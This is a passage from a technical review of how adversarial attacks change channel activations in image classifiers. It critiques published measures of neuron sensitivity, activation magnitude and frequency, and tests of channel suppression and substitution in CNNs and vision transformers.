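| Bayesian adversarial training | 0.267 | 51.9% |

Bayesian pruning halves the standard network's average shift but leaves its robustness practically unchanged. The pruned network has zeros in 75.9% of its units, and a unit that is always zero never shifts, so it lowers the average just as a dead channel does. If the zeros are spread evenly over the layers, the remaining units shift by about 0.037/0.241 ≈ 0.15 on average, twice the standard network's value.

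The Bayesian adversarially trained network is an exception in the other direction, with the largest shift in the table and nearly the best accuracy. A Bayesian network draws its weights at random, so part of the difference between two passes may come from the draw rather than the attack. Random draws can't explain the pretrained network's result on MNIST, where it had an average shift of 0.412, three times the standard network's, and 88.3% accuracy under attack. A large activation scale could produce such a shift, but this is a guess without the activation sizes.

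Transferred attacks also show that accuracy can change a lot while the average shift changes little. When Madaan and colleagues attacked the standard CIFAR-10 network with images made for another network, its average shift fell only from 0.077 to 0.065, while its accuracy rose from 13.8% to 41.7%.

Guo and colleagues computed σ itself for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each with several defences. Three of them also worked on the original neuron sensitivity paper, so this is not an independent replication. Networks with higher robust accuracy mostly did better on the structural measures, including σ. They note that TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for natural and perturbed images, does poorly on σ relative to its robust accuracy. In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, however, TRADES has a smaller shift than plain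 adversarial training. The ImageNet comparison is weak evidence because no defended ResNet-50 kept more than 1.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Whole-layer measures also support the main finding. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of representations arrange the same images relative to one another. Clean and adversarial representations differed strongly in standard networks but stayed similar in adversarially trained ones, regardless of the learning scheme. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant doesn't change CKA, so a difference in overall scale can't explain this result, though it might explain differences in raw σ.

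*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) also reports that, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, activations changed markedly less between successive attack steps, relative to their size, in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one. This is weaker support, since small changes in the same direction can add up to a large shift and large changes can cancel out.

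### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them in layers that exchange information between patches. It has no convolutional channels after the first step, so σ would need a new definition of the unit. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, use "neuron sensitivity" for a different measure in such a network. They score each neuron by its activation times its gradient, take the top few percent for the clean image and for the attacked one, and count the neurons that appear only in the second list. This count reflects changes in which neurons matter most, but it doesn't measure how much any neuron's activation changes.

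They applied it to 500 image pairs in a standard ViT-B with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. The share of such neurons was low in layers 0 to 2 and reached 30–40% in layers 3 to 8. With a 2% cut, it peaked at 60–70% in the later layers, then dropped sharply at the end. A 2% cut can flag far more than 2% of a layer because they select neurons separately for each patch. The similarity between clean and attacked versions of the token that summarises the image was high at first, declined gradually in the middle layers and fell steeply in layers 9 to 11.

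This resembles the growth with depth in VGG-16, but the attack makes some of the increase here unavoidable. The attack changes the image until its final representation has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with that of a chosen target image, so the representations in the last layers must diverge from those of the original image. The analysis includes no adversarially trained transformer, so it doesn't test whether adversarial training lowers sensitivity in this architecture.

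Islam and colleagues scaled down the neurons they had flagged and checked how many attacked images the network then classified correctly. Scaling down neurons only in the late layers, where most of the flagged neurons were, barely improved accuracy. Doing so in layer 0 alone restored high accuracy, even though the measured effect is smallest in the early layers. In their full evaluation, accuracy under their own attack rose from 0% to 71.6%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. They appear to have made the attacked images against the unmodified network, so an attacker who knew about the change might undo much of the gain.

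## Channel magnitude and frequency in standard and adversarially trained networks

Neuron sensitivity measures how much a channel's activation changes under attack, but not whether it rises or falls. Channel activation magnitude and activation frequency show the direction. Two teams plotted these scores at the penultimate layer in 2021. Bai and colleagues report that attacks generally raise activation, while Yan and colleagues report a shift from channels that support the correct class to channels that count against it.

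Differences between the networks probably don't explain the disagreement. Both teams attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-20, and their adversarially trained versions had robust accuracies of 46.5% and 46.6%. But the teams ordered, averaged and scaled the activations differently.

### A rise in magnitude

In Bai and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 and VGG-16, the magnitudes of the 512 channels were generally higher for adversarial images than for natural ones. They call this a signal-boosting effect and say it makes distortions accumulate from input to output. The plots cover only the penultimate layer, so they can't show whether distortions accumulate across layers.

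Adversarial training narrowed the gap in both architectures. Bai and colleagues say it did so by lowering the adversarial magnitudes, and they suggest that adversarial training limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch a difference between two inputs. This fits the smaller σ in adversarially trained networks, but they didn't measure the constant. A curve's height also depends on the network's scale, so the narrower gap within one network is better evidence than a lower adversarial curve.

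It is hard to tell which channels rose in magnitude because Bai and colleagues sorted the channels in descending order of "the magnitude" without specifying whether they meant natural or adversarial magnitude. They do specify that natural images set the order in their frequency plots, so each magnitude curve was probably sorted separately. If so, the two values at position 100 are the 100th-largest natural magnitude and the 100th-largest adversarial magnitude, which may belong to different channels.

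A made-up layer with four channels shows how much this matters:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for the right class | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | |
| Natural magnitude | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Adversarial magnitude | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 |

Both supporting channels fell and both opposing channels rose, and the average logit of the right class dropped from 7 to −7. Sorting each curve separately hides these changes. The natural curve becomes 4, 3, 2, 1 and the adversarial curve becomes 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, which looks like a uniform boost of 0.5.

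Separately sorted curves give the correct net change, here 4 × 0.5 = 2, because sorting doesn't affect a sum. But they understate how much individual channels moved, which adds up to 2.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 3.5 = 8, because pairing values by rank always gives the smallest possible sum of absolute differences. If Bai and colleagues sorted separately, their plots compare two distributions, and can show that average activation rose but not that it rose in most channels.

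The VGG-16 plots contain many more channels with zero magnitude than the ResNet-18 plots. These channels did not activate on any image in the set, so fewer than 512 channels contribute to the VGG-16 comparison.

### More even activation

The frequency plots don't have this problem, because both curves show the channels in the order set by the natural images. In the standard ResNet-18, adversarial images of one class often activated channels that natural images of that class rarely activate. They also activated the most commonly used channels less often, so their curve was flatter. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in other classes.

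Some flattening is unavoidable when channels are ordered using natural images. Sampling error contributes little, since a count over 1,000 images has a standard deviation of at most about 16. But Bai and colleagues don't plot a curve for random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation, so their results don't show how much of the flattening is specific to attacks.

In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the natural and adversarial frequencies were similar, but adversarial images still activated many of the rarely used channels, roughly numbers 350 to 500. Bai and colleagues repeated the frequency plots on street-view house numbers (SVHN) and on ImageNet:

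| Images | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class | ResNet-18 | Attack activates channels more evenly | Channels 350–500 still active under attack |
| SVHN, one class | ResNet-18 | Attack often activates channels 200–500 | Attack often activates channels 250–400 |
| ImageNet, dogs | ResNet-152 | Attack activates channels more evenly | Curves closer, adversarial frequencies still higher |

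Channels are numbered separately for each network, so the same number in different rows doesn't refer to the same channel. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES or MART (a variant that treats misclassified images differently in the loss), the rarely used but still active channels start at about number 200.

The ImageNet result is the hardest to interpret. Bai and colleagues took both ResNet-152 networks from public sources and attacked them with ε = 16, four times the usual ImageNet budget. They also pooled more than a hundred dog classes. An attack that turns one breed into another may leave the channels shared by all dogs active, so pooling can hide changes that would appear in the counts for a single breed.

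Low frequency on natural images doesn't establish that a channel is redundant or less important for the prediction, which is how Bai and colleagues describe the rarely used channels. In the four-channel example, channel 4 is the least active on natural images, but its rise of 3.5 lowers the correct class's logit by 7, half of the total drop.

### Supporting and opposing channels

Yan and colleagues sorted the channels by their weight for the class, so supporting channels are on the left of each plot and opposing channels on the right. In their standard ResNet-18, natural images activated the supporting channels strongly and often, while adversarial images tended to amplify the opposing ones. The attack reduced this network's accuracy to 0%.

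In the adversarially trained network, the two profiles were much closer. Under attack, its supporting channels were more active than those of the standard network and its opposing channels were less active. But adversarial images still activated about 150 opposing channels, from around the 350th to the 512th, much more than natural images did. For airplanes, Yan and colleagues describe the 300th to 512th channels as clearly active, with average magnitudes above a tenth of the largest channel's and frequencies above 40%. Yan (2022), the paper's first author, repeats in the thesis *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* that attacks over-activate opposing channels and under-activate supporting ones, and that adversarial training counteracts both.

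The ranges 350 to 500 in one paper and 350 to 512 in the other are positions in different rankings, one by natural frequency and the other by class weight, so their similarity does not show that the papers identified the same channels. Two random sets of 150 channels out of 512 would share about 44. Counting the overlap in one network would show whether the rarely used channels are the opposing ones, but neither team reports that count.

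Part of the pattern in the standard network follows from the attack's success. If an image was classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, then

$$\sum_k \left( w_k^{\text{wrong}} - w_k^{\text{right}} \right) \Delta F_k > 0 .$$

The changes must therefore favour the wrong class on balance in any network. The high number of channels involved is more informative, because a large enough rise in a single channel could also have flipped the label.

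The inequality also shows that an opposing channel isn't always harmful. Suppose a channel has weight −0.1 for "cat" and −0.3 for "dog". Raising its activation by 1 lowers the cat logit by 0.1 and the dog logit by 0.3, which makes it harder to get a cat misclassified as a dog. Over-activating such a channel does lower the true class's score, as Yan and colleagues say, but the predicted label depends on the difference between scores. Some of the 150 over-activated channels may therefore be harmless.

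Accuracy also partly explains why the profiles are closer in the adversarially trained network. The network still classified 46.6% of the images correctly under PGD-20, and the adversarial average includes them. Even when the attack succeeded, the correct class often ranked a close second, and it was in the top two for 71.7% of attacked images. Plotting successful and failed attacks separately would show whether the profiles also stay close when the network misclassifies an image.

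### A rise or a shift

Both descriptions can be true of the same network. In the four-channel example, total activation rises by 2 while activation moves from supporting to opposing channels.

Averaging over classes can also make a shift look like a general rise. Bai and colleagues may have used all the test images for their magnitude plots. If an attack lowers a channel on the one class in ten that the channel supports and raises it on the rest, the average goes up whenever the rise is more than a ninth of the fall. If most channels behave like this, magnitudes rise almost everywhere in a plot of all classes, even though the channels that support each class fall in that class's own plot.

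However, a change of label alone would not raise the averages. They would stay the same if the attack gave each image the activations of a natural image from another class and every class gained as many images as it lost. For the averages to rise, adversarial images must either keep some of the correct class's activation or activate the wrong class's channels more strongly than natural images of that class do. The second is plausible for PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped. Repeating the plots with an attack that stops near the decision boundary would test this explanation.

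Yan and colleagues' plots may hide a general rise in activation, because the researchers divide the averages by the largest one, possibly with separate divisors for natural and adversarial images. Separate divisors could also exaggerate the over-activation of opposing channels. For example, if the attack lowers the most active channel from 2 to 1.6, an opposing channel that stays at 0.4 appears to rise from 0.2 to 0.25. This shift is too small to explain activations that are "much higher" under attack, but the true increase may be smaller than it looks in the plots.

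The evidence is stronger for a shift in channel activation within each class than for a rise across all channels. Bai and colleagues' frequency plots show that attacks suppress the channels that natural images activate most often, which doesn't fit a rise in every channel. A plot of unscaled average channel magnitudes for one class, with channels sorted by their weight for that class, would test both accounts.

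### Automobiles and cats

Under PGD-20, the adversarially trained network of Yan and colleagues classified 69.0% of automobiles correctly but only 16.7% of cats and 25.5% of deer. For automobiles, the most active channels were usually those with the largest weights for the class. For cats, the most active channels ranked between 26th and 125th by weight.

Yan and colleagues suggest that this alignment between activation and relevance helps robustness. A link is plausible because a better-aligned class gets a higher logit from the same amount of activation. For example, if three channels have weights 3, 2 and 1, activations of 3, 2 and 1 give a logit of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, while the same activations in reverse order give 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. A higher logit usually leaves the attack a larger margin to overcome. Alignment may therefore reflect the size of the margin rather than be a separate cause of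 robustness.

The averages also include different proportions of misclassified images. Under attack, the network still classifies most automobiles correctly but misclassifies most cats. If the misalignment for cats appears only in the adversarial profile, these errors could be the cause. If it also appears in the natural profile, it is a property of the class that exists before any attack.

Two classes are too few to establish a relationship, especially when their accuracies differ so much. One could compute the rank correlation between weight and natural activation for each of the ten classes and compare it with the class's robust accuracy. Comparing the correlation with accuracy on natural images would also be useful, since a class that is hard to classify could score poorly on all three measures.

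### Did the suppression reach the intended channels?

Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), a defence by Bai and colleagues, rescales channels by their learned importance for each class. Yan and colleagues object that the CAS paper never showed that CAS suppresses the intended channels. Their own method, CIFS, scales channels by their relevance to the most likely classes.

The frequency plots in the CAS paper show that, in a network trained with CAS, adversarial images activate the rarely used channels much less. But this is a different network from the ordinary adversarially trained one, so its rarely used channels aren't the ones that remained active there. The plots also don't include class weights, so they can't show whether CAS suppressed channels that lower the correct class's score. Bai and colleagues also tested the extra classifier without the rescaling, and robustness didn't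 improve. This suggests that the rescaling is needed, but doesn't identify the channels on which it works.

So the objection is reasonable, at least if the intended channels are those that oppose the correct class. Bai and colleagues revised their paper in January 2022, after Yan and colleagues had published theirs. The revised abstract still includes the claims about higher magnitudes and more uniform activation, and has no response to the objection.

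*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* retested both defences under AutoAttack with two architectures, three datasets and three forms of adversarial training. Neither beat the unmodified network in any of the 18 settings, so their performance doesn't resolve the question either.

### Changes within a channel

The 2023 journal version of *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* adds the finding that adversarial images change only some of the positions within an activation map, a pattern that channel averages can't show. The finding motivated a defence that scales each position separately instead of multiplying a whole channel by one number.

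In the last block of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each channel's map has 16 positions. If a channel's average rises by 0.25, every position could have risen by 0.25, or four could have risen by 1 while the rest didn't change. The logits are the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a defence that acts before pooling. In the second case, halving the whole channel would also halve the 12 unchanged positions, whereas an element-wise method could in principle leave them as they are.

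Unchanged positions are expected after a ReLU. If 10 of the 16 positions are zero for both the natural and the adversarial image, at most six can change. The finding would be stronger if the count included only positions that are active on at least one of the two images, and if the attack were compared with noise of the same size. The count would also need a cut-off for what qualifies as a change, since few active positions will have exactly the same value before and after an attack.

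The location of the affected positions could also be informative. Near the end of a ResNet-18, each position draws on a region larger than a CIFAR-10 image, so a position can't be unchanged simply because the perturbation missed it. The changes in its inputs may have cancelled out, or the ReLU may have blocked the change.

### Other networks and newer work

The 2022 preprint of the element-wise paper repeated the magnitude and frequency plots on ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, using CIFAR-10 airplane images and each map's maximum instead of its mean. The paper reports higher robust accuracy for networks with the element-wise defence than for those with ordinary adversarial training, yet their natural and adversarial profiles differed more. Bai and colleagues had argued that, within one model, closer frequency profiles go with better robustness. The defended networks are only a weak counterexample,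 because the ResNet-18 lost most of its advantage under PGD when the attack focused on the added module.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* plots the distribution of average activations in the last block of a ResNet-18. Without the paper's defence, natural and adversarial images had similar distributions. With it, the adversarial distribution was clearly shifted, yet the defended network was more accurate under AutoAttack. Better robustness therefore does not require a small gap between natural and adversarial activations.

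The similar distributions in the undefended network agree with Bai and colleagues' finding that adversarial training narrows the magnitude gap. They are also compatible with the 150 over-activated channels, because neither distributions nor separately sorted curves show which channel has which value.

*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) uses another kind of score. It compares gating patterns, which record where units are on or off, in standard and robust convolutional networks. It separates the images by class and covers every layer, so it could help locate where the two kinds of network diverge before the penultimate layer. However, its images are greyscale and come from the training set, and a robust network may respond differently to unseen images.

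## How to test whether a high-scoring channel causes the error

A high score shows that a channel's activation changed a lot under attack. Whether that change helped flip the label depends on how later layers process it. This effect can be calculated exactly at the penultimate layer, but in earlier layers it has to be measured by altering the channel and recording how the output changes.

### The margin sum

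The margin $g$ is the logit of the true class $y$ minus the logit of a rival class $r$. Both logits are weighted sums of the pooled activations, so an attack changes the margin by

$$\Delta g = \sum_k \left( w_k^y - w_k^r \right) \Delta F_k .$$

Each term is one channel's contribution. The classes' constants cancel, because the attack doesn't change them.

Take the layer with channels A, B and C that ranked differently under each score, and suppose the weight differences $w_k^y - w_k^r$ are 1, 0.1 and −2:

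| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Change in pooled activation | 0 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Weight difference | 1 | 0.1 | −2 |
| Contribution to the margin | 0 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

Channel A has the highest σ but doesn't change the margin, because its activation only shifted position within the map. Channel B slightly helps the true class. Channel C has the lowest σ and accounts for the entire drop in margin. If the constants put the natural margin at 0.18, the adversarial margin is 0.18 − 0.4 = −0.22 and the label flips. Restoring C's natural value raises the margin to 0.28 and returns the label to the correct class. Restoring A's changes nothing, and restoring B's lowers the margin further, to −0.32.

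The layer's output is a plain sum, so a channel's contribution doesn't depend on the other channels. The calculation is therefore a causal test at this layer, and it needs no extra passes through the network. It doesn't show where the disturbance started, because C changed only in response to a change in an earlier layer.

When the test covers many images, each image needs its own rival class. The rival is the predicted class after a successful attack, or the wrong class with the highest logit after a failed one. Each image's change in activation should be multiplied by its weight difference before averaging, because averaging the two separately can hide the channel's effect. For example, suppose a channel's activation rises by 1 on half the images, where its weight difference is −1, and falls by 1 on the other half, where the difference is +1. Its average change is 0, yet it lowers the margin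 by 1 on every image.

### The minimum push on a neuron

Suri and Evans start from the opposite end and ask how far one neuron's output would have to move to flip the label. Adding δ to the pooled activation of channel $k$ changes the margin by $(w_k^y - w_k^r)\,\delta$, so the margin reaches zero at

$$\delta_k = \frac{g}{w_k^r - w_k^y} .$$

With more than two classes, we compute this for every rival class and keep the value closest to zero. In the example, the values are −0.18 for A, −1.8 for B and +0.09 for C, so C requires the smallest change.

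Dividing a channel's movement under a real attack by the minimum push gives the share of the natural margin that the channel used up, as long as both refer to the same rival. The shares are 0 for A, −0.56 for B and 2.78 for C. They add up to 2.22, and the label flips whenever the total exceeds 1. Each share equals the channel's contribution divided by the natural margin, with the sign reversed, so the minimum push and the margin sum give the same information at this layer.

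The formula can return a push that no image could produce. For example, a channel with a pooled activation of 0.5 after a ReLU can't fall by 1.8, because its activation can't go below zero. Suri and Evans found that roughly the last hundred of 512 neurons in their ranking barely varied over the dataset, so no input was likely to change them by the minimum amount needed. Checking each push against the channel's observed range would remove such cases.

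In their VGG-19 networks for CIFAR-10, the scaled minimum pushes followed similar distributions with standard and adversarial training. This fits the earlier finding that an adversarially trained VGG-16 tolerates no larger relative movement in its last convolutional layer than a standard one. But the scaling removes any overall difference between the two networks in the size of the pushes, so the result shows only that the distributions have similar shapes.

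### Correlation with importance

Zhang and colleagues tested whether sensitive channels matter for the error by correlating σ with a measure of importance. They ran targeted PGD on a standard VGG-16 and defined the importance of a penultimate-layer channel, for an adversarial image $x'$ with target class $t$, as

$$\varphi_k = w_k^t \, F_k(x') .$$

Ranking the channels by φ on each image and combining these rankings in a weighted vote gives one order per target class. The Spearman correlation between this order and the order by σ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a mean of 0.428. At that mean, one ranking accounts for about 18% of the variance in the other. For a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes, the correlation was above 0.35 for more than 85% of the classes.

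φ has a weakness: it uses the activation and not its change. Suppose one channel goes from 20 to 22 with a weight of 0.1 for the target class, and another goes from 0 to 1 with a weight of 1. The first has the higher σ (at least 2, against 1 if the second channel's map rises evenly) and the higher importance (2.2 against 1). But it raised the target's logit by only 0.2, while the second raised it by 1. Channels that are strongly active on most images can therefore score high on both measures without contributing to the attack.

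There is also a bias in the other direction, because an attack can succeed by lowering the true class's logit. A channel that causes this drop because its activation falls sharply has a high σ but not a high importance for the target. So 0.428 may overestimate or underestimate the link between σ and the error.

Replacing φ with the absolute contribution to the margin would fix both problems, but the contribution is a weight difference times a change in activation, so it correlates with the size of that change even if the weights are random. If the two factors vary independently and equally on a logarithmic scale, the rank correlation is about 0.7. The baseline should therefore come from shuffling the weight differences among the channels. Only a correlation above that baseline would mean that attacks favour channels with influential weights.

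#### The list similarity that falls below its minimum

Zhang and colleagues also compared only the top of each ranking. They print the Levenshtein similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ as

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{|a| + |b|},$$

which can't be lower than 0.5 for lists of equal length. The reported values nevertheless run from 0.46 to 0.72, with a mean of 0.554.

The code probably counted each substitution as two edits, a deletion plus an insertion. Tessl's documentation page *string distance* describes a function in Python's Levenshtein package that does this and returns a similarity between 0 and 1. Under this rule, $S$ is the length of the longest sequence of channels that both lists contain in the same order, divided by the length of one list.

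The choice changes what the result means. For lists of 20, a mean of 0.554 under the printed formula corresponds to about 18 edits out of a possible 20, so the lists would be almost unrelated. Under the other rule, the same mean would indicate that more than half of each list matches in the same order. Random lists of 20 from 512 channels would score below 0.1 under that rule.

A single pair of 20-channel lists can't give 0.46 under either rule, because the possible values are 0.025 apart under the printed formula and 0.05 apart under the second. Lists of 50 channels fit all three reported figures under the second rule (23/50, 36/50 and a mean of 277/500), but figures rounded to the same number of decimal places would fit by chance one time in eight. Reporting the number of shared channels would avoid this ambiguity when the test is repeated. In an early preprint, Zhang and colleagues used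 set overlap and called it "extremely high", but in the later version they claim only a "certain positive correlation".

Under attack, the most sensitive channels' responses shifted towards the image background, while those of the least sensitive channels hardly changed. This is close to what a high or low σ already means, so it adds little evidence about the label.

### Groups of channels that support a class

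A more direct comparison keeps the sign of the change and sorts the channels by the class they support. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng rank channels by their importance to each class. One method uses a separate image-and-text model to match a channel's activations to class names. The other sets a channel to zero and measures the average drop in the class's logit on natural images of that class. At the penultimate layer, the drop for an image $x$ is exactly $w_k^c F_k(x)$, so this second ranking favours channels with both a high weight and a high activation for the class.

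The top $k$ channels form the class's group. Kulkarni and Weng attacked five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 50-step PGD and measured how much each group's average activation changed, relative to its value before the attack:

| Group | Successful attacks | Range over networks | Failed attacks | Range over networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | −33.3% | −62.7% to −17.8% | −48.3% | −84.8% to −13.4% |
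| Class predicted after the attack | +32.6% | +15.8% to +56.9% | – | – |
| Other classes | +0.2% | −1.4% to +2.8% | −4.5% | −19.9% to +13.4% |
| In no group | −0.2% | −2.0% to +0.6% | −11.7% | −25.1% to +4.5% |

Every successful attack causes some shift from the true class to the new one, so the failed attacks are more informative. On average, they lowered the true class's group of channels even more than the successful attacks did, so a large fall in supporting channels isn't enough to cause an error. The successful attacks differed in that they raised one rival class's group.

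This comparison is weaker because it is between different images. An image that resists the attack may have started with a larger margin, so it could stay correctly classified despite a larger fall. The percentages are also relative to different starting values. A rival class's group is usually less active before the attack, so a 33% rise there may be smaller in absolute terms than a 33% fall in the true class's group.

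Kulkarni and Weng conclude that failed attacks lower the activation of all neurons. This is true of the averages but not of two of the five networks, where the other classes' groups rose by 5.1% and 13.4%. The leftover group may also be small. With $k = 50$, the value they use for their CIFAR defence, ten groups without overlap would cover 500 of the 512 channels in a ResNet-18.

### Suppression

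If a channel causes errors, turning it down should prevent some of them. Zhang and colleagues took the most sensitive 10% of channels in a standard VGG-16 and multiplied their outputs after the activation function by a factor β below 1. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of channels chosen at random from the rest, and averaged the results over three draws.

At β = 0.95, both versions had similar accuracy on natural images, and the one with suppressed sensitive channels was more robust. The paper plots this advantage without stating its size. At lower β, the order reversed. Accuracy on natural images collapsed at about β = 0.7 when the sensitive channels were suppressed, whereas suppressing random channels had little effect. If β applies in all 13 convolutional layers, a signal that passes through a suppressed channel in each layer shrinks to 0.95¹³ ≈ 51% of its size at β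 = 0.95, and to 1% at β = 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues infer that sensitive channels are responsible for both accuracy and robustness. But suppression acts on the whole activation and not just on the part that the attack added. At the penultimate layer, multiplying channel $k$ by β changes the margin by $-(1 - \beta)(w_k^y - w_k^r) F_k$, whatever the attack did to the channel. Removing one channel completely from the three-channel example gives these margins:

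| Removed channel | Natural image | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| A | −0.82 | −1.22 |
| B | −0.02 | −0.52 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 |

When A, the channel with the highest σ, is removed, the classifier no longer predicts the natural image correctly, even though A did not contribute to the error under attack. The collapse at low β therefore shows that the sensitive channels carry information the classifier needs, but not that they cause errors under attack.

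The random channels are also a poor match for the sensitive ones. Ranking by raw σ favours channels with large activations, and multiplying by 0.95 removes more from a large activation than from a small one. If the sensitive channels average 5 and the random ones 0.5, suppression removes an average of 0.25 from each sensitive channel and 0.025 from each random one. A fairer control would draw random channels with the same average activation on natural images. The attack also has to be rerun on each modified network, because adversarial images made for the original may fail simply because the network has changed.

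Ranking by the minimum push gives no better result. Suri and Evans hoped to improve robustness by pruning the neurons with the lowest average minimum push, but no amount of pruning did so while preserving accuracy. Removing the 20% with the lowest averages reduced accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the features, starting with those that had the highest averages, made almost no difference.

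Kulkarni and Weng instead suppress channels by class. Their defence predicts a label in a first pass, then keeps only that class's group of channels at the penultimate layer in a second pass. In a WideResNet-34-10, robust accuracy under the strongest combination of nine attacks was 56.1% without the defence, 57.5% with groups from the image-and-text model and 57.9% with groups from the zeroing test. Random groups, a good control because they mask just as many channels, gave 56.2%.

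However, the gain appeared only when the first pass also used an image with added random noise. Without the noise, both kinds of group stayed at 56.1%, and the noise alone produced no gain. If the first pass predicts the wrong class, the mask protects that class's channels and preserves the error. The test therefore can't show whether undoing the shift between groups would have corrected those images.

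### Substitution

Swapping activations between the natural and the adversarial image isolates the change itself. Coppola and Lee call this an adversarial intervention. They split the network into a first part $g_A$, up to and including the layer under study, and a second part $g_B$. With $h = g_A(x)$ and $h' = g_A(x')$, they choose a set Φ of channels and build

$$h^\Phi = h \cdot m + h' \cdot (1 - m),$$

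where the mask $m$ is 0 for channels in Φ and 1 for the rest. The result is the natural image's activations with only the channels in Φ taken from the adversarial image. They feed it through $g_B$ and measure the average effect on the logits and on accuracy:

$$\mathrm{AEL}_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\| g_B(h) - g_B(h^\Phi) \bigr\|_2, \qquad \mathrm{AEA}_\Phi = 1 - \Pr\left( \hat{y}^\Phi = y \right),$$

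where $\hat{y}^\Phi$ is the predicted label after the swap. The 1 is the accuracy before the swap, since they use only images that the network classifies correctly. A single channel's score is the average over all sets of a given size that include it. For sets of three out of 16 channels, there are 560 sets, and each channel is in 105.

They applied this to the first convolutional layer of three standard networks, with Auto-PGD as the main attack. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where that layer has 16 channels, swapping one channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 points. Swapping the worst three lowered it by 98 points, though most sets of three had a small effect. In an EfficientNetV2 on a small subset of ImageNet, swapping some sets of four out of 32 channels lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. A small network that separates handwritten 3s from 7s was harder to disrupt, and it took swapping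 seven of 16 channels to lower its accuracy by more than 70 points.

Three channels together thus did more than three times the damage of the most damaging single channel. This can happen even if the channels don't interact, because accuracy depends only on whether each image's margin crosses zero. If an image has a margin of 1 and each swap lowers it by 0.4, the effects on the margin add up, but one or two swaps leave the label unchanged and three flip it.

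AEL avoids this threshold, but it has no sign, so a swap that favours the true class counts as much as one that harms it. AEL also counts logit changes that don't affect the probabilities. For example, adding 1 to each of ten logits gives an AEL of 3.2 but leaves every probability the same. The change in the margin is a better measure because it avoids both problems.

Two other attacks on the same ResNet-20 reduced accuracy sharply only after nearly all channels had been swapped. They were Carlini–Wagner, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that causes a misclassification, and HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs. Coppola and Lee suggest that these attacks spread their effect over more channels. A simpler possibility is that both stop just past the decision boundary, so leaving out almost any channel that helps the attack is enough to keep the image on the correct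 side.

#### Kernel size

The channels that did the most damage tended to have kernels with a large ℓ2 norm. Coppola and Lee reason that a larger kernel multiplies the perturbation by larger numbers. At any position, the output changes by at most the kernel's norm times the norm of the perturbation under the kernel. For 27 inputs and ε = 8/255, the perturbation's norm is at most √27 × 0.031 ≈ 0.16, so the output changes by at most about 0.16 times the kernel's norm.

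The kernel's norm can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling a channel changes the norm but not the effect of a swap. The correlation is also based on less data than its 240 points suggest, because they come from only 16 kernels, with each channel counted once for every set size from 1 to 15.

#### The last convolutional layer

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a similar substitution at the other end of the network. It replaces one pooled activation in the forward pass on the natural image with its adversarial value and measures the change in probability. The main example is a ResNet-18 that classified 8,200 CIFAR-10 test images correctly before a seven-step PGD attack and none of them afterwards.

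It's better to record a channel's effect in logits than in probabilities, because the same change in the logit margin can change the probability by very different amounts. With two classes, lowering the margin from 10 to 8 reduces the true class's probability by 0.0003, whereas lowering it from 1 to −1 reduces the probability by 0.46.

In practice, Li and colleagues use a shortcut to rank channels. They multiply each activation by its class weight, compute a confidence interval for each class, and measure the gap between the intervals for the original and adversarial classes, which is zero if the intervals overlap. They say sorting by the difference between the two values is equivalent to sorting by the substitution's effect, but they prefer the intervals because the results are more stable.

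The equivalence doesn't hold if each class uses its own weights, as their description implies. The shortcut then compares $w_k^r F_k(x')$ with $w_k^y F_k(x)$. Channel A's pooled activation is 1 on both inputs, so substituting it has no effect. But with weights of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rival, the shortcut gives 0 × 1 − 1 × 1 = −1, which looks like strong suppression. The margin contribution avoids this problem and takes no longer to compute.

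Another method is to paste small regions of the adversarial image into the natural one and map where this changes the classifier's probabilities most. Channels that respond in those regions rank higher. The pasting tests whether the pixels cause the change, but a channel is linked to that change only because it responds in the same location.

#### Testing high-σ channels directly

Neither paper checks whether the channels with the highest σ are the ones that do most damage. Substitution can answer this at any layer. One ranks the channels by σ on half of the images, then uses the other half to swap the top tenth and, for comparison, random tenths with similar natural activation:

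```
for each image pair (x, x') that the attack flips, with true label y:
    r = label predicted for x'
    h, h' = outputs of layer l for x and x'
    for each set S of channels:
        u = h,  with the channels in S taken from h'
        v = h', with the channels in S taken from h
        harm[S]   += margin(h, y, r) - margin(u, y, r)
        repair[S] += margin(v, y, r) - margin(h', y, r)
```

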